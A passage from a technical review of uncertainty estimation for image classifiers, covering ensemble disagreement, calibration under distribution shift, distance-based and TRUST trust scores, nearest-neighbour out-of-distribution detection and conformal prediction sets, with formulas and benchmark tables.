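| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

If two members of an ensemble give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, they disagree, whereas if both give 0.5, they are both undecided. The average is 0.5 in each case, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of the averaged prediction is also the same, but the spread between members differs. A developer can use this spread to choose which images to label next, because a new label is more likely to help where the members disagree.

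If the input is a meerkat and both members give "ape" a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's total uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, even though neither of its two labels is correct. The uncertainty would be the same if the members had agreed on a correct answer with the same confidence. Members trained on the same data, usually with the same architecture, could easily make the same mistake.

There are also objections to mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) notes, for example, that it isn't highest under complete ignorance. If an ensemble's members were spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, their mutual information would be 0.28 bits, about half that of two members at 0.9 and 0.1. The paper argues for splitting the variance for each label instead. For members at 0.9 and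 0.1, the total variance of 0.25 consists of 0.09 from the members' own uncertainty and 0.16 from their disagreement. Splitting the variance doesn't help with the meerkat, because two identical predictions have no variance between them either.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on what the developer plans to deploy. If they will deploy a single ensemble member and don't know which one is best, disagreement between the members is epistemic. If they will deploy the average as one combined model, the disagreement becomes part of that model's entropy, which would conventionally count as aleatoric. For example, if two members predict 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, and the full bit of uncertainty would then be aleatoric even though the members' predictions haven't changed.

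### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared these methods under increasingly severe shifts. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. Their ensembles had ten members, and each dropout prediction averaged 128 passes.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the distortions grew stronger. The table gives the quartiles of the ECE over the shifted test sets, so an upper quartile of 0.288 means the ECE was at least that large on about a quarter of them.

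| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

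On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a smaller error than the ensemble at the lower quartile but a much larger one at the upper quartile. A temperature chosen on clean images corrects too little once accuracy drops. The ensembles' advantage didn't come simply from having more parameters. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, neither its accuracy nor its calibration improved under medium or strong shifts. Five members were enough to get most of the benefit of ensembling.

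The results on other kinds of data were less consistent. On handwritten digits, the best method under strong shift was stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. But it had the lowest accuracy on clean digits, and the researchers struggled to make it work on larger datasets. In data on online ad clicks, they simulated shift by randomly replacing categories such as product codes. Temperature scaling had a median ECE of 0.113, worse than the ensemble (0.100) and an unadjusted network (0.097).

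Classes absent from training were even harder. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included sixty unknown classes. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

More recent tests of small networks show much the same pattern. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a ResNet-18 with Monte Carlo dropout had 93.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.021 on CIFAR-10. At the highest corruption severity, its accuracy fell to 57.8% and ECE rose to 0.251. Deep ensembles again had the best accuracy and calibration.

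### What pretraining changes

Developers now often start from a foundation model, which has learned general features from a very large collection of images, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers to test how this and other choices affect calibration. The shifts in their eight tasks were more realistic than digital noise. They included mammograms from a different scanner, differently stained tissue slides and wildlife photographs from new locations.

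Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. A separate comparison of model sizes indicated that the improvement came from pretraining, not size. Ensembles of three classifiers were better calibrated under shift than their members were on average, with or without pretraining.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found ways to improve temperature scaling under shift. For a single model, adding photographs of textures to the data used to choose the temperature helped, at about one for every ten familiar images. This worked even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. For ensembles, the added textures often made calibration worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered the confidence enough. Scaling each member before averaging worked better under shift than scaling the average, although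 the reverse was often true on familiar data.

*Beyond Overconfidence* suggests that some of the apparent robustness of newer models comes from two errors that cancel out. It compared six architectures and found that the recent ones were underconfident on familiar ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which made the older models more overconfident but moved the newer ones towards correct calibration. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, the ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

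This also explains how temperature scaling can worsen calibration. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016 by making the model more confident. But underconfidence gives a model some protection against shift, which temperature scaling removes. For EVA, another recent model, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.034 at the highest corruption severity. A developer who expects large shifts might do better to leave such a model underconfident. This advice may not apply to medical images. On four biomedical datasets, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new.

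### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether foundation models pretrained on satellite and aerial photographs cope better with shifts in those images. They reviewed 152 papers on geospatial foundation models, none of which reported a measure of calibration.

They compared 16 encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into features. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery and seven on ordinary photographs. The last was a simple baseline with random filters and no pretraining. The researchers kept every encoder fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features, using four datasets with 10 to 45 classes. They then corrupted the test images with simulated clouds, sensor noise and motion blur, each at five severities. The clouds covered from about 20% to 100% of the pixels, and the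 blur smeared the image over 3 to 21 pixels.

| Test images | Mean accuracy, all encoders | Mean ECE, satellite pretraining | Mean ECE, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
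| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The two groups had similar accuracy and calibration on clean images, but satellite pretraining led to a larger calibration error for every corruption at every severity. Nearly all the models became overconfident. Low accuracy is excusable when clouds hide the whole scene, but a well-calibrated model's confidence would then be close to chance.

An encoder's calibration on clean images barely predicted its calibration under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. $\tau$ was 0.07 between the encoders' ECE rankings on clean images and at cloud severity 3, so only about 54% of pairs kept their order. For accuracy, $\tau$ was 0.39. These values are imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but agreement with the clean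 ranking declined with severity for all three corruptions. Sensor noise also scrambled the calibration ranking in a similar test on image segmentation, where the model labels every pixel.

Swin-Tiny, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs, had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) of the 16 models on clean images, at 0.064, but the lowest at cloud severity 3, at 0.09. Temperature scaling raised its ECE under cloud by 0.069. The model was probably underconfident before scaling, like the recent models in *Beyond Overconfidence*.

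On average, temperature scaling barely changed calibration under cloud. At severity 3, the satellite encoders' mean expected calibration error (ECE) went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles of five linear classifiers helped some encoders and not others. For the Prithvi encoder, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5.

This is a weak test of ensembles, though. All five members used the same features, so if clouds make a forest's features resemble a lake's, every member is misled in the same way. A regularised linear classifier on fixed features also has a single best solution, so the members will be nearly identical if they train for long enough. Ovadia and colleagues built their ensembles from whole networks trained separately, so the satellite results don't show that those ensembles would fail in the same way.

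Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which infers a distribution over possible functions instead of choosing one, roughly halved the expected calibration error under heavy cloud. But it tripled the error on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that satellite pretraining makes features too rigid. Corruption changed the satellite encoders' features less than other encoders' features, even though both groups lost as much of the information needed for the task. The features still looked normal to the linear classifier, so it stayed confident. This evidence is only correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, had rigid features but was among the least overconfident. The two groups also differed in architecture and size, and training on ordinary photographs often includes deliberately blurred and recoloured images, which may have prepared those encoders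 for the corruptions.

### Whether abstaining still helps

Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether the models could avoid errors by abstaining on the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. The gain in accuracy shrank to zero as severity increased. It became slightly negative for the most overconfident encoders (the random-filter baseline under cloud and three satellite encoders under sensor noise), meaning their rejected answers were right more often than their accepted ones.

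Part of this decline is unavoidable. If a model's accuracy is $a$ and at least 10% of its answers are wrong, rejecting 10% of all its answers can raise its accuracy by at most $a/9$. That is 9.3 percentage points at an accuracy of 0.84 but only 1.7 points at 0.15. A gain near zero at the highest cloud severity therefore doesn't prove that the scores have become useless.

The excess AURC gives better evidence, because one can compare it with what random scores would produce, which is about $-a \ln a$.

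| Test images | Mean accuracy | Measured excess AURC | Expected from random scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.26 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.367 | 0.51 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.285 | 0.71 |

The last two columns are rough because they use the average accuracy of all the encoders, but they still indicate that the ranking itself got much worse, not only that there were more errors to rank. Even under full cloud cover, the scores were on average better than random. A hospital or mapping agency could still use them to decide which images to check first, but rejecting a fixed 10% of images would leave nearly all of the errors.

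### Do more accurate models have better uncertainty under shift?

There is some evidence that more accurate models are also better calibrated under distribution shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found this correlation, and found that larger models were better calibrated under shift, though slightly worse calibrated on familiar data. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites similar results from Wiles and colleagues for larger models and larger pretraining datasets. Roschewitz and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers were also more accurate and better calibrated. In most of the conditions Lehmann and colleagues tested, more accurate encoders tended to have a lower ECE, with a $\tau$ of about 0.4 to 0.6.

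Some of the correlation between accuracy and calibration under shift is built into the measure of calibration error. If two models both have an average confidence of 0.8 on shifted images and accuracies of 0.7 and 0.5, their calibration errors are at least 0.1 and 0.3. The more accurate model looks better calibrated even if neither model's confidence changed under the shift.

Accuracy on clean images, which developers can measure before deployment, is a much weaker guide to calibration under shift. In the satellite tests, the rank correlation ($\tau$) between the encoders' clean accuracy and their ECE at cloud severity 3 was only 0.27. The two groups of encoders had nearly the same clean accuracy, but one group had a far larger calibration error under every corruption.

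Models that lose similar amounts of accuracy under shift can differ in how much their uncertainty changes. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested object detectors on pictures in unfamiliar styles, such as tattoos. Detection performance on the tattoos fell by about 76% for Faster R-CNN and 69% for RT-DETRx. Faster R-CNN's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, almost doubled from 0.80 to 1.57, while RT-DETRx's barely changed.

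Most of these comparisons measure calibration, and there is much less evidence on whether more accurate models are better at ranking their answers by confidence under shift. Strong models can differ widely in this ability even on familiar data. Galil and colleagues found a vision transformer that was right on 99% of ImageNet images when it answered only the 47% it was most confident about, while an EfficientNet couldn't reach 99% at any coverage. In the satellite tests, more accurate encoders tended to have better excess AURC on clean images, with a $\tau$ of about 0.73. Under cloud and sensor noise this relationship no longer held and in places reversed, with a $\tau$ as low as −0.53. The reversal may be misleading, because the excess AURC of random scores peaks at an accuracy of about 0.37 and falls towards zero below that. Among very inaccurate models, the least accurate can therefore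 get the best excess AURC without ranking its answers well.

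## Trust scores from distances to the training data

Most of the scores described so far come from the network's own output, so a confident mistake gets a high score. An alternative is to check whether the training examples nearest to the input have the label that the network predicts. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, turned this comparison into a number, the trust score. "Distance-ratio trust score" is a clearer name, because the score divides one distance by another, and it avoids confusion with Harikumar and Rana's TRUST score. The method needs only the classifier's predictions and a set of labelled examples, so it works with any classifier and requires no retraining.

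### How to compute the score

The method begins by removing unusual examples from each class, because an input near an odd or mislabelled example shouldn't count as close to the class. For each training example $x$, it computes $r_k(x)$, the radius of the smallest ball around $x$ that contains $k$ examples of the same class, including $x$ itself. A large radius means that $x$ lies in a sparse region. The method then drops the fraction $\alpha$ of each class with the largest radii.

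Suppose a class has five examples on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. With $k = 2$, the radii are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7, so $\alpha = 0.2$ removes the example at 10. This increases the distance between the class and a new input at 9 from 1 to 6. The change is an improvement if the example at 10 was mislabelled. If it was a rare but genuine member, such as an odd view of an aeroplane, correct predictions for similar aeroplanes will get lower trust scores.

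The next step is to measure how far the new input $x$ is from the remaining examples $\hat{H}_\ell$ of each class $\ell$. If the classifier's answer is $h(x)$, the trust score is

$$\xi(h,x) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}} = \frac{\min_{\ell \ne h(x)} d(x, \hat{H}_\ell)}{d(x, \hat{H}_{h(x)})}.$$

A score above 1 means that the predicted class is the nearest one. A score below 1 means that another class is nearer, so a classifier that copied the label of the nearest remaining example would have predicted a different class.

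Jiang and colleagues set $k$ to 10 and chose $\alpha$ by cross-validation, but they skipped the filtering on large image datasets to save time. The distances can be between raw inputs or between features from any layer of a network.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem compares the classifier with the Bayes-optimal classifier $h^*$, which always chooses the most probable class for an input. Let $M_\ell$ be the true high-density region of class $\ell$, which $\hat{H}_\ell$ estimates from $n$ examples, and let $\epsilon_n$ be the largest error in these estimates. Let $a$ be the distance from $x$ to the true region of the predicted class, and $b$ the distance to that of the nearest other class. With enough training data, both of these statements hold with high probability for every input and every classifier:

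$$\xi < 1 - \gamma - \frac{\epsilon_n}{a + \epsilon_n}\left(\frac{b}{a} + 1\right) \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) \ne h^*(x),$$

$$\frac{1}{\xi} < 1 - \gamma - \frac{\epsilon_n}{b + \epsilon_n}\left(\frac{a}{b} + 1\right) \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) = h^*(x).$$

The terms with $\epsilon_n$ shrink towards zero as the training set grows. If they are negligible and $\gamma$ is 0.2, a score below 0.8 means the best possible classifier would give a different answer, and a score above 1.25 means it would give the same one. Between 0.8 and 1.25 there is no guarantee.

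The margin $\gamma$ comes from an assumption that the nearer class is the likelier one:

$$\frac{d(x, M_i)}{d(x, M_j)} < 1 - \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(y = i \mid x) > P(y = j \mid x).$$

Much of the result follows directly from this assumption. A score below 0.8 means that some other class is less than 0.8 times as far away as the predicted one. By assumption, that class is more probable, so the best classifier wouldn't choose the predicted one. The harder part of the proof is showing that distances to a finite sample of examples are close enough to distances to the true regions.

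The theorem assumes that each class lies near a smooth surface with few dimensions, apart from a small share of noise that the filtering can remove. The bound on $\epsilon_n$ therefore depends on the surface's dimension $d$ rather than the number of pixels. But one part of the bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/(2d)}$, so halving that part takes 16 times as many examples for a two-dimensional surface and about a million times as many for a ten-dimensional one.

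An answer that agrees with the best classifier can still be wrong, because even the best classifier misclassifies some ambiguous photographs. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe the score as a way to detect unreasonable decisions, not to predict every error.

The theorem applies to every input, including shifted ones, but only if the assumption holds for them too. The assumption may fail for a blurred ape, because the blur could move the ape's features closer to those of the bears. For a meerkat, the assumption has no useful meaning, and the model's agreement with the best ape-or-bear classifier is no reason to trust its answer.

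### Equal ratios at different distances

This example shows what a ratio leaves out. Suppose class A is a single point at (0, 0), class B is a single point at (8, 0), and the classifier assigns all four of these inputs to A.

| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| (−4, 0) | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| (3.85, 0) | 3.85 | 4.15 | 1.08 |
| (−100, 0) | 100 | 108 | 1.08 |

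The inputs (2, 0) and (−4, 0) both score 3, even though (−4, 0) is twice as far from A. Every point with a score of 3 lies on a circle of radius 3 around (−1, 0), and only the points inside it score higher. Lowering the threshold enlarges the circle. At a threshold of 1.25, it reaches from (3.56, 0) to (−32, 0), which is four times as far from A as B is. Inputs far from all the training data can therefore pass the threshold, as long as they are on the side of the predicted class facing away from the other class.

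Very remote inputs get low scores. An input at distance $r$ from A can be at most $r + 8$ from B, so its score can't exceed $1 + 8/r$, which approaches 1 as $r$ grows. But inputs halfway between the two classes also score about 1. A user who sees a score of 1.08 can't tell whether the input is (3.85, 0), which is probably either A or B, or (−100, 0), which may be neither. The difference matters to a person reviewing the case, because choosing between A and B makes sense only for (3.85, 0).

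### The experiments of 2018

Jiang and colleagues first trained a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on each of five tabular datasets from the public UCI repository. They ranked the test inputs by trust score and by the classifier's confidence, and checked how often the classifier was right on the highest-ranked inputs and wrong on the lowest-ranked ones. The trust score did better across the datasets and classifiers.

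The trust score also did better than a ratio that compares the two nearest classes regardless of the classifier's prediction. Apart from the filtering, the two ratios differ only when the predicted class isn't the nearest one. Much of the trust score's advantage therefore probably came from those cases.

The trust score's advantage over the classifier's own confidence scores shrank as the classifier improved. When Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network for longer on a small set of digits, its confidence scores came closer to matching the trust score but remained somewhat worse.

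On larger image datasets, the trust score gave little or no improvement. The networks were 99.1% accurate on MNIST (handwritten digits), 95.5% on SVHN (house numbers), 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 70.5% on CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". That network was wrong on almost 30% of its test images, so high accuracy can't explain the result.

They attribute the weak results to the high dimension of image data, but this may not be the whole explanation. They also measured distances between the logits, and between the features of the layer before the logits, both in full and compressed to 20 dimensions. The choice of representation made little difference. Features this close to the output may already contain the network's mistake. If a network represents a bear as it would an ape, the bear's nearest neighbours in feature space will be apes, and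 the trust score will support the wrong answer.

All of these test sets resembled the training data. Jiang and colleagues suggested that the score could help detect distribution shift. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) later tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations* by training a network on handwritten digits and showing it pictures of clothes. The network was often about 99% confident that a shirt was an eight, but the clothes had significantly lower trust scores than the digits. Images that a separate outlier detector flagged had a mean trust score of 0.971, compared with 1.319 for the rest.

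Geometrically, remote inputs should have a mean trust score near 1, but an ambiguous digit would also score near 1. Clothes are far-OOD for a digit classifier, so this is an easy test. The difference in means also doesn't show how many images would fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

### Keeping the distance instead of the ratio

Using the distance to the training data directly is a simple way to tell remote inputs from ambiguous ones. In the example with classes A and B, the distances to the nearest class are 2, 4, 3.85 and 100, so (−100, 0) now stands out. The disadvantage is that (3.85, 0), which lies almost halfway between the classes, is no farther from the training data than (−4, 0), so it doesn't stand out.

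The distance also doesn't depend on the classifier's answer. If the classifier wrongly answered B for (2, 0), the ratio would fall from 3 to 1/3, but the distance to the nearest class would still be 2. The distance is therefore better for detecting foreign inputs, while the ratio is better for detecting wrong answers.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, took the direct approach. They scale each image's features to unit length and measure the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image, whatever its class. If $z^*$ is the scaled feature vector of the new image and $z_{(k)}$ that of its $k$-th nearest neighbour, the distance is

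$$r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2.$$

The detector rejects an image if its distance to the training data exceeds a threshold. The developer typically sets this threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, and the detector rejects the other 5% as outliers. Choosing the threshold this way doesn't require any foreign images.

On CIFAR-10, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the MSP also accepted an average of 58% of foreign images across five collections. On the same network, the nearest-neighbour distance with $k = 50$ accepted 29%. Mahalanobis distance, which assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cluster, accepted 38%. On photographs of places, though, the nearest-neighbour distance accepted 48%, compared with 43% for the energy score, which is computed from the logits.

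The result depends heavily on the features. Sun and colleagues report that the distance does poorly with a standard classifier's unscaled features, and that scaling them to unit length is essential. After scaling, the distance measures only differences in direction, so (−4, 0) and (−100, 0) would both move to (−1, 0) and the distance between them would be zero.

The share of foreign images accepted also depended on the training method. It fell from 29% to 11% with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. Near-OOD images were still difficult. The contrastively trained network accepted 39% of images from CIFAR-100, whose classes are absent from CIFAR-10 but often similar to the ones it contains.

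*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the same distance and sets the threshold so that a chosen share $\alpha$ of the images in a reference dataset have a $k$-th neighbour distance above it. If the network was trained on those images, new familiar images may lie further from their neighbours than the reference images do, and the actual rejection rate would then be higher than $\alpha$.

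### Learning how much the neighbours matter

The distance-ratio trust score uses a fixed formula that leaves out the classifier's confidence. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents NeighborAgg, which learns how to combine that confidence with distance information.

For each class, NeighborAgg finds the input's $K$ nearest training examples and converts each distance $d$ into a similarity, $e^{-d}$. It feeds these similarities and the classifier's probabilities into a small neural network trained on a labelled validation set to predict the correct class. The new trust score is the probability this network gives to the classifier's original answer.

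Xiong and colleagues compared it with the MSP and the distance ratio. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Data | Classifier | MSP | Distance ratio | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (tabular) | Logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Letters (tabular) | Random forest | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.965 |
| Letters (tabular) | Neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
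| Landsat (tabular) | Logistic regression | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Landsat (tabular) | Random forest | 0.903 | 0.885 | 0.912 |
| Landsat (tabular) | Neural network | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.918 |
| Card default (tabular) | Logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.676 |
| Card default (tabular) | Random forest | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.693 |
| Card default (tabular) | Neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |
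| MNIST | Neural network | 0.905 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| FashionMNIST | Neural network | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural network | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.875 |

The distance ratio did worse than the MSP in six of the nine tabular comparisons, so the advantage that Jiang and colleagues found on tabular data isn't universal. The ratio was weakest on the credit card default data, where a customer's nearest neighbours may not predict well whether the customer will default. NeighborAgg beat both scores in all nine comparisons.

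On images, NeighborAgg was at most 0.005 better than the distance ratio, which is within the variation between repeated runs. The ratio did better than the MSP on MNIST and CIFAR-10, unlike in 2018. The two groups used different networks, which may explain the difference.

Xiong and colleagues also varied the features with the type of data, measuring distances between raw inputs for the tabular datasets and between the classifier's own features for images. NeighborAgg can partly compensate for poor features by giving more weight to the classifier's probabilities. On the Landsat data, it tended to give the probabilities more weight for classes where it gave the neighbours less, with a correlation of −0.90.

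This flexibility could be a weakness for inputs far from the training data. An input far from every class has similarities close to zero, so the small network's output depends almost entirely on the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier is 99% confident that an image of a shirt is the digit eight, NeighborAgg may well give that prediction a high trust score. Xiong and colleagues treat OOD detection as a separate goal, and suggest that their approach could be extended to it by treating inputs far from all classes as OOD.

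### Adjusting sets of possible labels

Trust scores can also help decide how many labels a model should return. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of a single label. It uses held-out labelled examples to choose a cut-off so that the set contains the correct label with a given probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds only on average, so the sets could contain the correct label for nearly every easy image but miss it for many hard ones.

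In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) let the cut-off vary with the MSP and the distance-ratio trust score. They sorted test images into bins by these two scores and measured how far the share of sets containing the correct label was from 90% in each bin and, separately, in each class. "LT" marks versions of the datasets in which some classes have very few training images.

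| Dataset | Method | Mean gap by score (points) | Mean gap by class (points) | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Standard | 6.35 | 7.23 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet | With trust score | 4.37 | 6.02 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet-LT | Standard | 4.47 | 8.32 | 50.4 |
| ImageNet-LT | With trust score | 2.21 | 7.92 | 58.6 |
| Places365 | Standard | 5.78 | 4.99 | 14.2 |
| Places365 | With trust score | 4.38 | 4.98 | 16.0 |
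| Places365-LT | Standard | 5.55 | 5.34 | 43.5 |
| Places365-LT | With trust score | 1.72 | 5.65 | 37.1 |

The gap by score fell on all four datasets, which was partly expected because the method adjusts for the same two scores that define the bins. The gap by class, a more independent test, fell on both versions of ImageNet, stayed the same on Places365 and rose slightly on Places365-LT.

The improvement on ImageNet came with much larger sets, which grew from an average of about 4 labels to 22. With a different rule for building the sets, which penalises large ones, the average grew only from 3.0 to 5.8 labels, and the gap by score fell from 7.03 to 4.45 points. Kaur and colleagues don't compare their method with one that uses only the MSP, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the trust score.

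Kaur and colleagues computed the trust score from the features of the network's second-to-last layer. The score is useful to their method only if low scores tend to occur when the network ranks the correct label far down its list. The rank correlation between the score and the correct label's position was −0.53 on ImageNet but only −0.29 on Places365-LT, and they warn that their method may not help where this relationship is weak. The 90% guarantee also requires the held-out examples and the new inputs to come from the same distribution, so it no longer applies once the data shift.

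## Whether a trust score separates typical data from outliers

The TRUST score, which Harikumar and Rana proposed in June 2025, needs only the network and the input, unlike distance-based trust scores, which rely on stored training examples. It compares the input with an altered copy that the network classifies with near certainty. *TRUST* presents the score as a way to rank answers, find rare and mislabelled images, and detect OOD inputs. The evidence is much stronger for ranking answers than for the other two uses.

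### How the TRUST score works

Harikumar and Rana assume that a large network's features form many small clusters that are far apart. Each cluster has a mode, the point where its training examples are densest. An input near a mode resembles many training images, so the network's answer should be more reliable. Mapping every cluster in a large training set would be impractical, so their method starts from the input and looks for the nearest mode.

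1. The network classifies the input $x$ and gives an answer $\hat{y}$.
2. An optimiser searches for a small change $\Delta x$ to the pixels that makes the network nearly certain of $\hat{y}$:

$$\min_{\Delta x} \; -\log p_{\hat{y}}(x + \Delta x;\, T) + \lambda \lVert \Delta x \rVert_1$$

3. The network computes the features $f(x)$ and $f(x + \Delta x)$. The TRUST score is the cosine of the angle $\omega$ between them:

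$$\cos \omega = \frac{f(x) \cdot f(x + \Delta x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert f(x + \Delta x) \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96.

The term $\lVert \Delta x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. At the optimum, a pixel changes only if the change lowers the loss by at least $\lambda$ per unit, which can leave many pixels unchanged. This sparsity reduces the risk of moving the image into a different cluster.

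Harikumar and Rana set $\lambda$ to 0.001 and the temperature $T$ to 5. The temperature matters because the network is already nearly certain about many images. If a two-class network's logits differ by 10, its MSP is 0.99995, so the optimiser has almost nothing to improve. Dividing the logits by 5 lowers the MSP to 0.88, so the optimiser keeps changing the image.

The method does not check whether any training images lie near the altered copy. It treats a point where the network is nearly certain as a mode, but networks can be nearly certain about inputs unlike anything in their training data. If a digit classifier is very confident that an image of a shirt is an eight, the image may need little change to reach a mode and could get a high TRUST score. The distance-ratio trust score at least compares the shirt with real digits.

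### Does the cosine resist noise?

Harikumar and Rana argue that noise in a network's weights makes ordinary confidence scores unreliable and that the cosine is less sensitive to it. Suppose the measured angle $\omega$ has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The cosine then has an error of about $\sigma \sin\omega$, which is never more than $\sigma$ and is less than a tenth of $\sigma$ at 5 degrees. Their theorem is that the cosine puts two inputs in the wrong order no more often than a score with an error of $\sigma$ added directly.

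The difference between two cosines shrinks along with the error. Cosine falls as the angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees, so ranking inputs from highest to lowest cosine gives the same order as ranking them from smallest to largest angle. If two inputs have true angles of 5 and 6 degrees, an error of 1 degree in each measurement can reverse their order in both rankings.

| Score | True difference | Error in each score | Chance of the wrong order |
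|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 1 degree | 1 degree | 24% |
| Cosine | 0.0017 | 0.0015 and 0.0018 | 24% |
| Cosine with the error added directly | 0.0017 | 0.0175 | 47% |

The theorem compares the last two rows. The cosine looks better only because the alternative score's error is ten times the difference it has to detect. The theorem doesn't show that a real network's confidence is that noisy. This objection follows from trigonometry alone, though Harikumar and Rana don't discuss it.

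They also argue that more computation makes the estimate of the mode more precise. A longer search does find a better solution to the optimisation problem, but the same noisy weights still define that problem. Long searches also seem to add little in practice. In the supplement's CIFAR-10 results, accuracy on the 60% of images with the highest scores was 99.62% after 10 steps and 99.65% after the full 10,000.

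The assumption that clusters are well separated relies on another theorem, that random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly at right angles to each other. But a trained network's features aren't random points. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the features of unfamiliar dogs largely overlapped with those of cats.

### How well it ranks answers

The TRUST score may work even if the noise theorem doesn't explain why. Harikumar and Rana ranked test images by score and measured accuracy on those with the highest scores. The last column below divides the excess AURC, calculated from the published accuracy and AURC, by the excess AURC that random scores would give, so it is 0 for a perfect ranking and about 1 for a random one.

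| Test images | Accuracy on all | Top 80% | Top 60% | Top 20% | Excess AURC relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.06% | 98.19% | 99.65% | 100% | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, LogitNorm network | 94.36% | 99.21% | 99.82% | 99.95% | 0.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 83.52% | 85.86% | 88.25% | 93.46% | 0.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 76.29% | 85.36% | 93.33% | 100% | 0.2 |
| ImageNet | 85.62% | 86.52% | 87.17% | 92.20% | 0.7 |

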